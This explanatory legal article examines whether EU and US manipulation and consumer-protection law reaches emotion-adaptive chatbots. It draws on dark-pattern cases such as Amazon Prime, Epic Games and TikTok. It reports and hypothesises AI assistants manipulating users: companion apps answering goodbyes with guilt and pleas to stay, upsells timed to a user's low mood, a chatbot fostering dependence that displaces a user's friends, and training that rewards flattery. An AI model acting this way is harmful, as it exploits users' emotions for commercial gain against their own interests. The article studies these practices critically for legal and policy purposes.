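# Can existing manipulation law reach conversational AI that adapts to users' emotions?

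## Assistants that respond to emotion, and the law on manipulation

An emotion-adaptive assistant is a conversational AI system that infers its user's emotional state and changes its replies, timing or offers in response. Examples include a customer-service voice agent that slows down for a confused caller, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT when it softens its tone for a distressed user. Companion chatbots, which are meant to provide a continuing personal relationship with the user, depend on this ability more than most products.

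Much of this adaptation is harmless, and some is good service. The legal difficulty starts when a company's system uses the same inference to steer the user toward something that mainly benefits the company, such as chatting for another hour, buying a more expensive plan or keeping a subscription they had meant to cancel. The EU and the United States both have laws against manipulating people, but legislators and courts developed most of them with advertisements, sales pitches and web pages in mind. Lawyers disagree about how far these laws apply to conversations.

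*Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) compares the statutory definitions of companion chatbots in California and New York. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's is narrower, covering only systems that retain information between sessions, ask emotional questions unprompted, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exclude customer-service bots. Under either definition, a product's function determines whether it is covered, regardless of what its maker calls it.

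### How an assistant tracks emotion

An assistant that responds to emotion must first infer it. When a user types "can't sleep again" at two in the morning, both the words and the hour are clues. Voice input adds pitch and pace, and a camera adds facial expressions. Typing behaviour (speed, pauses, deletions) is another possible signal. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a university law clinic, and BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, report that the chatbot DeepSeek collects typing patterns, though this does not show that it infers mood from them.

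For the machinery itself, a research prototype gives the clearest view. Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, connected a webcam to a language model that explains difficult concepts. A neural network turns each stretch of video into probabilities for seven basic emotions, and the system converts these into four states that matter to a learner: engaged, confused, frustrated and bored. A single frame may catch only a blink, so the software smooths the readings and keeps a running belief b(s), the probability that the user is in state s. It then picks the action a with the highest value of

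Σ b(s) · Q(s, a), summed over the four states,

where Q(s, a) is the worth, calculated beforehand, of taking action a with a user in state s. The actions include giving an example, offering an analogy, simplifying, summarising, acknowledging frustration, or leaving the reply alone. The change can come in the middle of an answer, at the end of a sentence.

Commercial assistants also have memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, the assistant has since April 2025 drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as facts the user asked it to save. The 2026 version also combines information from old chats and updates the result automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. OpenAI says the aim is to spare users from repeating themselves and, for example, to avoid giving a vegetarian steak recipes. In 2024 the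 company also told Axios that it steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Still, emotional information can be useful without being labelled as such. A note that a user is going through a divorce, for example, also indicates when she is likely to be low. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat that such a note came from does not necessarily delete the note.

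The simplest way for a developer to adapt the reply to the user's inferred state is to insert that state into the text the model reads before it answers. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), a research project that trains models on simulated users, inserts a record of the user's memories, thoughts and feelings, followed by a checklist. One item concerns how to tailor the reply to the user's emotional state. Others direct the model to serve the user's long-term goals rather than merely cater to their preferences.

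Last, the system needs a way to reward some replies over others. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model toward the answers those people preferred. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) observe that users of companion chatbots often reward reassurance, so this training can amplify the appearance of empathy. It also makes it less clear who is responsible, because users supply much of the feedback. A product team can get a similar result without retraining the model by running two versions of the app and keeping the one with fewer cancellations.

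The choice of reward largely determines how a system uses its inferences about emotion. Schuchert and Holz rewarded their system when users were engaged, meaning attentive to an explanation, and penalised it when they were bored, confused or frustrated. In their trial with 20 people, participants reported learning more than with an unmodified model and spent 21 per cent less time in the conversation. If a company rewards renewals instead, the same process favours whatever keeps people paying, which may be guilt or unsolicited flattery.

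### Explicit detection and ordinary sensitivity to tone

People discussing "emotional AI" often conflate two kinds of system. In one, a component measures emotion and passes on a score. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* describes a commercial example, a voice interface that attaches measures of vocal expression to each sentence the user speaks, then answers frustration in an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. Hume AI also advertised that it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, to optimise the product for user satisfaction. The company set 13 November 2026 as the date when access to the product ends.

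An ordinary language model has no such component but can behave in much the same way. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people answer a sad message, so when it predicts the words that follow one, it tends to produce condolences. Teo and colleagues call this emulated empathy and stress that it can emerge from the conversation without anyone designing it.

Google's voice models show that the presence or absence of a labelled emotion feature is a poor guide to whether a model responds to emotion. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a setting for one older model, Affective Dialog, which developers can switch on to make the model respond to tone of voice and emotional expression. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March 2026, does not support that setting, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Yet Wu and Ding (2026), in Google's launch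 announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, say the new model adjusts better than its predecessor to a user's frustration or confusion, at least in Google's customer-service product.

The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, so a model that detects sadness from typed words alone falls outside it. An inspector looking for a "sadness score" may also find none, even in a system that reliably treats sad people differently.

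These documented features concern tone, patience and convenience, but there is also evidence of commercial pressure. Some of the best of it concerns how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say farewell, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies to the farewell contained guilt, neediness, a teaser or some other pressure to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product named Flourish, produced no such replies. These messages are retention appeals, meaning messages that aim to keep a user who has signalled that she wants to leave or cancel.

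Such appeals work, at least briefly. In an experiment with 1,161 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral farewell, 3.60 after the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, and 0.93 after it said it needed them ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). But the audit used new accounts or new conversations and very short chats, so the apps had almost no information about the supposed user's feelings. The audit documents pressure on users who say goodbye, but provides little evidence about whether any app puts more pressure on lonely users.

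### How this differs from a fixed dark pattern

A dark pattern is a design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. The familiar ones are on-screen elements such as a pre-ticked box, a countdown timer, or a refusal button that reads "No, I like paying full price". A designer creates each one once, large numbers of people see the same version, and an investigator can take a screenshot of it.

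Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, contrast these with dark patterns that a model generates as it talks, using the dialogue so far and what it knows about the user. They add that such patterns can come from a deliberate commercial goal or from training that had no such goal. The influence is part of the conversation, so it comes in the same voice as the useful answers around it. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant scripted to include manipulative turns. Four in five participants flagged none of those turns, and the group without a warning tool followed the steered recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time. No group used an honest assistant, so the result is better evidence that people miss the steering than of how much it changes their choices.

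Conversational influence also varies by person and by moment. The same assistant may answer one user's goodbye with a cheerful goodnight and another's with a plea to stay, or respond in both ways to the same user on different days. An authority that opens its own test account sees only how the system treats the tester, which may differ from how it treats other users.

An AI companion can also influence a user over months, whereas a countdown timer works within minutes. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC identify memory, mirroring of the user's mood, human-like design and constant availability as the features that build the bond. Teo and colleagues argue that the relationship can itself create weaknesses that the user did not have when she signed up. A message such as "I'll miss you, sleep well" is harmless on its own, but the two-hundredth may be part of a pattern that has changed how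 someone spends her evenings.

### The laws that matter

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) is the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. It applies to any business that deals with consumers, in any medium, and national authorities enforce it through national legislation. The usual test is a practice's likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably informed, observant and careful. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would repeal the directive and re-enact its substance as a directly applicable regulation (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so the UCPD remains in force.

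In the United States, the nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. It does not mention any technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban, and private individuals cannot sue under it, although many states have consumer laws that allow private claims.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and spread it to the public. A private chat between one subscriber and a bot will often fall outside that description. Article 25 also excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers.

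The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, to record and use information about a person, and sets stricter conditions for sensitive categories such as health. It therefore applies most directly to what an assistant infers and remembers about a user, and less directly to how the assistant then persuades them. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC doubt that consent means much when it comes from a person in distress.

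Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists forbidden uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since February 2025, when the European Commission also published non-binding guidelines on interpreting them.

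### The example assistant

This section applies each legal test to the same invented product, a chatbot that a company sells by monthly subscription. The chatbot infers from one user's typed messages that she is lonely late at night. It then does three things.

- (a) When she says goodbye, it answers with guilt: it had hoped she would stay, and the nights are long without her.
- (b) It shows her the offer of a more expensive plan when her mood is low.
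- (c) Over six months it becomes her main confidant, the one she tells things to before, and then instead of, her friends.

The company tuned the system to increase retention, the share of subscribers who stay, and this behaviour resulted, though no engineer wrote instructions for it. De Freitas and colleagues recorded conduct like (a) in real apps. Conduct (b) is speculation about what such tuning could produce, and none of the studies described above looked for it.

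The three views of the law disagree about whether current rules already forbid what this assistant does, given that nobody designed the pressure and no two users receive it alike. On the first view, consumer law is enough, because it judges a commercial practice by its effect on customers' decisions, and a sentence can affect those decisions just as a button can. On the second view, the AI Act's bans already apply, because Article 5 covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those intended to distort it. On the third view, lawmakers have to write new rules, because the existing ones were made for other problems. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) makes this argument about the AI Act and people who form relationships with chatbots.

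## The view that consumer law is enough: what the dark-pattern cases established

People who think consumer law is enough point first to its broad wording. Its main tests aren't limited to any particular technology, and most apply whether or not the company intended harm. On this view, if Amazon may not use page after page of obstacles to wear down subscribers who try to cancel, a chatbot company may not use pleading messages to do the same.

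These laws have also cost companies a lot of money. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players to buy things by accident. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime subscription.

### Who makes the argument

In *The Luring Test* (2023), a post on the FTC's business blog, staff attorney Michael Atleson applied this reasoning to chatbots, warning companies against using generative AI to steer people into harmful choices. He compared this to the designs in earlier FTC cases about in-game purchases and attempts to cancel services. He wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals. A staff post has no legal force, and the agency's leadership has since changed, but the statute is the same.

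Some scholars had reached a similar position before chatbots were common. Hartzog (2015), in *Unfair and Deceptive Robots*, argued that the FTC was the best regulator for consumer robots because it had long experience of judging communications and product design. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered Americans a dubious identity-protection plan. About 11 per cent accepted it on a neutral screen, 26 per cent when the screen used mild dark patterns, and 42 per cent when it used aggressive ones. Luguri and Strahilevitz argued that existing bans on unfair and deceptive practices already covered many such designs.

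In Europe, this argument comes mostly from trade associations responding to the planned Digital Fairness Act. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association of technology companies, describes EU consumer law in its position paper *Digital Fairness Act* (2025) as a set of principles that can adapt without constant revision. It argues that the law already prohibits shaming people for refusing an offer and making subscriptions hard to leave, and that the real problem is that national authorities enforce it unevenly and lack staff and technical tools. In October of that year, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked the Commission for an updated enforcement strategy instead of a new act, with guidance based on behavioural research. A joint industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) the following March states that Europe is "not short on rules".

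In *A Digital Fairness Act* (2025), Germany's digital industry association Bitkom relies on the UCPD's bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and on its list of practices that are always unlawful. Bitkom points out that obstacles to ending a contract can make a practice aggressive, and that the Commission's guidance describes the directive's general clause as future-proof. ACT (2026), an association of app developers, likewise wants flexible, technology-neutral rules and warns against prescribing particular designs.

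On the day the Commission proposed the act, the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that it would add duties before authorities had fully enforced existing ones. Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge*, also sets out the association's worry that a broader definition of vulnerable consumers would push companies to monitor behaviour and process sensitive data. That worry applies less to a product that already infers loneliness from its users' messages.

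All these associations represent companies that a new act would regulate, but the Commission's own 2024 review partly supports their view. It found that the main consumer directives were still fit for purpose in principle but were becoming less effective against dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Martins Prieditis, an official in the Commission's justice department, has since suggested that better enforcement alone cannot repair the framework, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *A Growing Stakeholder Divide on the DFA*.

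The industry papers contain little about chatbots. The existing rules DIGITALEUROPE lists for them are human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a right to reach a human in some financial services, and a right to human review of certain automated decisions. It relies on the AI Act to address manipulation by chatbots, so its position is closer to "existing law as a whole is enough" than to "consumer law is enough".

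### The tests themselves

Section 5 of the FTC Act contains two separate prohibitions, one of which covers deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. "Material" means likely to affect what a consumer does or chooses regarding a product. The FTC does not have to show that any particular customer believed the claim. When a company aims a practice at a group such as children or the terminally ill, the agency judges it from the standpoint of an ordinary member of that group.

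Unfairness requires no falsehood at all. Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994, and it has three conditions, all of which the FTC must prove:

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

A small loss to each of many people can add up to substantial injury. Emotional distress alone ordinarily does not count, which limits the use of the substantial-injury test against companion chatbots.

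Neither prohibition requires intent. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach to misleading practices in a 2015 case about a single customer of the cable company UPC in Hungary. He had asked which period his last bill covered so that he could cancel when it ended. UPC gave him an end date a month too late, and he had to pay for extra weeks of a service he no longer wanted. The court held that this was a misleading commercial practice even though UPC had misinformed only one person, and whether or not it had meant to. This precedent helps the consumer-law view, since a chatbot's messages also reach one person at a time. But it may not cover a chatbot's plea for a user to stay, because UPC had stated a false fact and such a plea may contain none.

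### The subscription statute

The US also has the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which governs online "negative option" sales. In these sales, usually automatically renewing subscriptions, the seller takes a customer's silence as agreement to further charges. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the seller must clearly and conspicuously disclose all material terms, obtain the customer's express consent, and provide simple mechanisms for stopping the charges. The disclosure must come before the seller collects billing details.

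ROSCA matters as much for its remedies as for its duties. In a first case under Section 5 alone, the FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty, and the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* removed the agency's usual way of obtaining refunds through the federal courts. A breach of ROSCA counts as a breach of an FTC rule, which makes both refunds and civil penalties available. A company can breach ROSCA without bad intent, but civil penalties also require that it knew, or that the circumstances imply it knew, that its conduct was unlawful.

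The $1 billion civil penalty against Amazon complicates the claim that general consumer law needs no additions. The penalty depended on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed because sellers had found new ways to enrol people online.

### FTC v. Amazon

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that shoppers on their way to the checkout repeatedly saw a prominent button offering free delivery with Prime, next to a much less noticeable way of declining. It also alleged that some purchase buttons did not make clear that pressing them also started a subscription. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) summarises the agency's theory that these designs exploited cognitive biases to push people into particular actions.

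Joining took one or two clicks, but leaving, according to the complaint, meant getting through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. During that process, Amazon reminded members of the benefits they would lose and offered them other terms. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* recounts that Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Amazon changed the process shortly before the FTC sued, but the agency alleged that problems remained.

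On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, Judge John Chun decided part of the case. The final order, which OpenClassActions reproduces, lists three of his conclusions: ROSCA applied to Prime, Amazon had broken it by collecting billing information before disclosing all the material terms, and two executives were exposed to personal liability because they had the authority to control the sign-up and cancellation processes. Amazon had argued that it disclosed the terms when it obtained consent to use the billing details. According to Courthouse News, the judge found that this argument did not fit the text of the statute, and that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon given the images of its own pages, which showed the sequence in which the checkout collected the information.

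The judge also denied Amazon's motion for a ruling in its favour, as Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) notes. He left the jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple".

The jury never reached a verdict because the parties settled on 25 September, the second day of a trial that the court had expected to last 30 days, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC said this was only the third ROSCA case in which it had obtained a civil penalty. It also published phrases from Amazon's internal documents, in which one employee called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and another described leading customers into unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". Such evidence is valuable to the agency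 because it bears on what the company knew. A company that had only tuned a chatbot to retain users might have no such documents.

Under the order, Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime and may no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Members must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process must not be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The conduct terms will bind Amazon for a decade, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the Click to Cancel Rule*. Amazon did not have to admit wrongdoing, as Legal Reader notes. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes the company as saying that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

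The precedent is therefore much narrower than one would expect from the sum. A court ruled on the order in which a website disclosed terms and took billing details. But no court ruled that the Iliad pages were unlawful, or that reminders and counter-offers can make a cancellation process too difficult, so a chatbot company could distinguish its own case fairly easily.

European authorities had dealt with Prime's cancellation process earlier. After consumer groups complained, Amazon agreed with the European Commission and national authorities in July 2022 to let EU customers cancel in two clicks. The authorities relied on the UCPD and imposed no fine.

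### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC tried to turn its cancellation cases into a general duty. In October 2024 it adopted the "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. The Eighth Circuit appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis required for rules with that much economic impact. The court did not decide that such a duty was beyond the agency's powers.

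Its decision restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only "prenotification" plans, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. In such a plan, a seller announces each shipment and sends it unless the customer refuses, as a book club might. On 11 March 2026 the FTC restarted the process with an advance notice, the earliest formal stage of rulemaking. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC included no draft text in the notice and asked whether existing tools are already enough. Comments were due by 13 April, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026), and enforcement under ROSCA continues in the meantime.

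Proskauer sees the Amazon settlement as evidence that the FTC has ample power without the rule. That is fair for large companies with a paper trail, but for everyone else "simple" still has no detailed federal definition, and local lawmakers have started to write their own. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

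### Epic Games, in two jurisdictions

The Epic case involved no subscription, so the FTC could not use ROSCA and relied on the unfairness test. It alleged that *Fortnite*'s buttons were confusing and inconsistent, and that players could be charged with a single press. A player could buy an item while waking the game from sleep mode, or by hitting the wrong button while trying to preview the item. Until 2018, children could buy the in-game currency without a parent's approval. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. According to the FTC, the company had received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges, and its employees had raised concerns.

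The allegations fit the three conditions. Unwanted charges are a financial injury, and they were substantial in total. Players could not reasonably avoid purchases they did not know they were making, and accidental purchases benefit only the seller. Epic settled in December 2022 for $245 million in refunds, and the order bars it from charging players through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent. A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy. Like Amazon's case, this one ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory.

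In May 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic about €1.1 million for different features of the same game, under the Dutch version of the UCPD. It objected to messages that directly urged children to buy, which the directive prohibits in all circumstances. It also objected to countdown timers in the game's shop that gave a false impression of when items would disappear. The authority reasoned that children are especially susceptible to that kind of pressure. Epic contested the decision. The case is relevant to chatbots because part of it depended on how the messages were worded and who was reading them.

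### Article 25 and the TikTok findings

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act at first seems the obvious provision to apply to manipulative chatbots. It covers platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, and it does not mention intent.

Article 25's second paragraph removes much of the article's scope by excluding practices covered by the UCPD or data protection law. If a platform obstructs a paying customer who wants to cancel, it is engaging in a commercial practice, so the UCPD applies and Article 25 does not. If it tricks her into accepting tracking, data protection law applies instead. Bitkom and DIGITALEUROPE both cite Article 25 as a defence against subscription traps, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. Bitkom also says Article 25 explicitly covers endless scrolling,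 but the article does not mention scrolling.

The remaining scope of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act includes deception that isn't aimed at selling something to the person deceived. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), partly under Article 25. It found that X misled other users about which accounts were authentic by selling its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. The rest of the decision concerned X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

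The Commission has used other provisions against TikTok. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their services create and to take effective measures against them. On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do so for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night, and its screen-time tools seemed ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, the scientific literature and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

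TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The findings are still preliminary, and the Commission has meanwhile issued two more sets of preliminary findings against the company, one in July on the protection of minors and one on 6 November on its "For You" feed.

The November findings are the best European evidence that the law can deal with more than fixed screens. No two users see the same feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed supplies more of whatever kind of video a user interacts with, including videos about sadness and isolation. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators deliberately focused on videos that were lawful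 and within TikTok's own rules. They analysed about 20,000 of them with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want and to stop relying on signals such as how long they watch.

The harm in this case comes from repetition. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains why TikTok's evidence did not capture it. The company supported its risk rating with the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed, but that number cannot show whether someone is receiving a fifth permitted video on the same sad theme.

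| Case | Design | Legal basis | Main proof | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, US, 2025 | Prime sign-up prompts; "Iliad" cancellation pages | FTC Act, Section 5; ROSCA | Images of the checkout; internal documents | Settlement: $1bn penalty, $1.5bn refunds, new sign-up and cancellation processes |
| Epic Games, US, 2022 | Buttons that charged players at one press; locked accounts | FTC Act, Section 5 (unfairness) | Game screens; over a million complaints; employees' concerns | Settlement: $245m refunds, consent required for charges |
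| Epic Games, Netherlands, 2024 | Direct appeals to children to buy; misleading timers | Dutch law implementing the UCPD | Wording of the appeals; behaviour of the timers | Fine of about €1.1m, which Epic contested |
| X, EU, 2025 | Paid "verified" tick without meaningful checks | Digital Services Act, Article 25 | How X awarded the tick | Part of a €120m fine |
| TikTok, EU, February 2026 | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommendations | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Risk reports, internal data, research, expert interviews | Preliminary finding; possible fine of up to 6% of global turnover |
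| TikTok, EU, November 2026 | Personalised feed that repeats harmful themes | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | About 20,000 videos; internal documents | Preliminary finding; possible fine of up to 6% of global turnover |

### From screens to conversations

Most of the consumer-law cases covered here involved fixed screens that led to a payment, so the loss appeared on a bank statement. A chatbot's influence on one lonely subscriber may not lead to a payment that anyone can attribute to it.

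Two older American settlements come closer. In 2022 the internet-telephone company Vonage agreed to refund $100 million after the FTC alleged, among other things, that it had made customers cancel by speaking to a live "retention" agent, who could be hard to reach. The agency treated a compulsory conversation as an obstacle under ROSCA. In 2014 the dating company JDI Dating agreed to pay about $616,000 after the FTC alleged that it had sent members automated messages from invented admirers and made them pay before they could reply. JDI was using software to exploit people's wish for companionship, and ordinary deception law was adequate. But the lie was that a person had written the messages, and the woman in our example knows she is talking to a chatbot.

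Her case gives mixed results under the American tests. ROSCA's duty to provide a simple way to cancel does not apply to conduct (a), the guilt when she says goodbye, because ending a chat does not cancel a subscription. It would apply if the company required her to cancel through the chatbot, which then pleaded with her for ten minutes. Vonage's retention agents would be a fairly close comparison.

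If a chatbot answers an ordinary goodbye by saying it is lonely, the FTC would have to argue that this is a misleading representation. The company would reply that no reasonable adult believes a program gets lonely. Materiality would also be hard to prove, because De Freitas and colleagues measured only a few extra messages after such appeals, and the FTC would need to connect those messages to a choice about the product, such as renewing the subscription. An unfairness claim looks weaker still, since a slightly longer chat is not in itself a substantial injury.

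Conduct (b), offering her the expensive plan when her mood is low, fits the precedents better because she loses money. Even if every detail of the offer is accurate, the FTC could allege a deceptive omission, because the company did not tell her that her mood had triggered the offer and she might have refused if she had known. An unfairness claim would depend largely on whether she could reasonably have avoided the loss. Epic's players could not avoid purchases they did not know they were making, whereas she knows she is buying something and is free to refuse. The FTC's best reply is that people cannot guard against a trigger they do not know about, but no court has decided whether that is enough. Advocacy groups made related arguments in a January 2025 complaint to the FTC about the companion chatbot Replika.

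That leaves (c), the six months in which the chatbot gradually takes the place of her friends. The American consumer cases offer little help because she has made no identifiable purchase and no single message is at fault. The nearest precedent is the November finding against TikTok, in which the Commission treated the accumulation of individually harmless material as the danger. But that finding is based on duties that only very large platforms owe, and a company that sells private chats by subscription may not be a platform.

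## The view that the AI Act's bans already apply

In conduct (c), the example assistant gradually takes the place of the woman's friends. The AI Act may suit this conduct better than consumer law does, because Article 5 does not require a purchase. Its bans on manipulation protect people whether or not they are acting as consumers, and they cover psychological harm as well as financial loss. The bans are not limited to public platforms, so they also cover a private chat between one subscriber and a bot. Companies based outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there.

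The two bans that matter for emotion-adaptive assistants are the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a), which concerns the techniques a system uses, and the exploitation ban in Article 5(1)(b), which concerns the people it takes advantage of. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that the exploitation ban can apply to therapy and emotional-support chatbots, and that it can outlaw even a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, whatever its maker intended.

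Much of the support for this view comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. The paragraph numbers cited below are from the February text. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a summary of the adopted version, gives the same conditions for both bans and the same maximum fines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Guidelines bind the Commission when it applies the law, unless it can justify departing from them.

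### What each ban requires

The manipulation ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold, as the European Commission explains in paragraph 60:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. This means that they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
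4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The exploitation ban also has four conditions, which paragraph 98 sets out:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits vulnerabilities that are due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group.
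4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or another person, or is reasonably likely to.

The exploitation ban does not mention an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that vulnerability already reduces this ability in the people the ban protects. That makes a case easier to bring on behalf of a child, for instance. But the woman in our example is simply lonely, and paragraph 109 excludes loneliness from the exploitation ban because anyone may experience it. It adds that exploiting loneliness may still breach the manipulation ban, so her case depends mainly on that ban.

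Her chatbot easily meets the first condition, since a company sells it by subscription. Companies that supply general-purpose assistants have responsibilities too. For example, in paragraph 40 the European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques to take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design, user controls and restrictions on use.

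### From technique to harm

In addition to the four conditions, paragraph 61 requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition. An authority could not establish a breach by combining a manipulative message with an unrelated decision and an unrelated illness.

Paragraph 84 of the Guidelines gives an example that includes every step from exploitation to harm. A company's well-being chatbot, meant to help people live healthily, exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively, without resting or drinking water. They follow advice they would not otherwise have followed, and one has a heart attack. The Commission considers this prohibited even if the company never intended it.

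An authority can act before the harm happens if it has enough evidence that the harm is likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life effects. Under paragraph 94, the authority should also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it.

The argument that the bans apply to the example assistant has a different weakness for each kind of conduct. When the chatbot shows her the expensive plan because her mood is low, the technique affects her decision to buy fairly directly, but a somewhat higher monthly fee is unlikely to be a significant harm. When it makes her feel guilty for saying goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that she may stay longer, but does not show that staying longer harms her. Her gradual loss of friends could be serious enough, but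 the company would say that she was already withdrawing from people and bought the product for that reason.

Paragraph 96 gives the company some help by excluding harms that result from outside factors the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in her personal life that the provider does not know about. The best answer is that the company can hardly call this user's loneliness unknown or unforeseeable when its chatbot inferred it and changed its replies accordingly. An authority would still have to show that the chatbot made her isolation worse.

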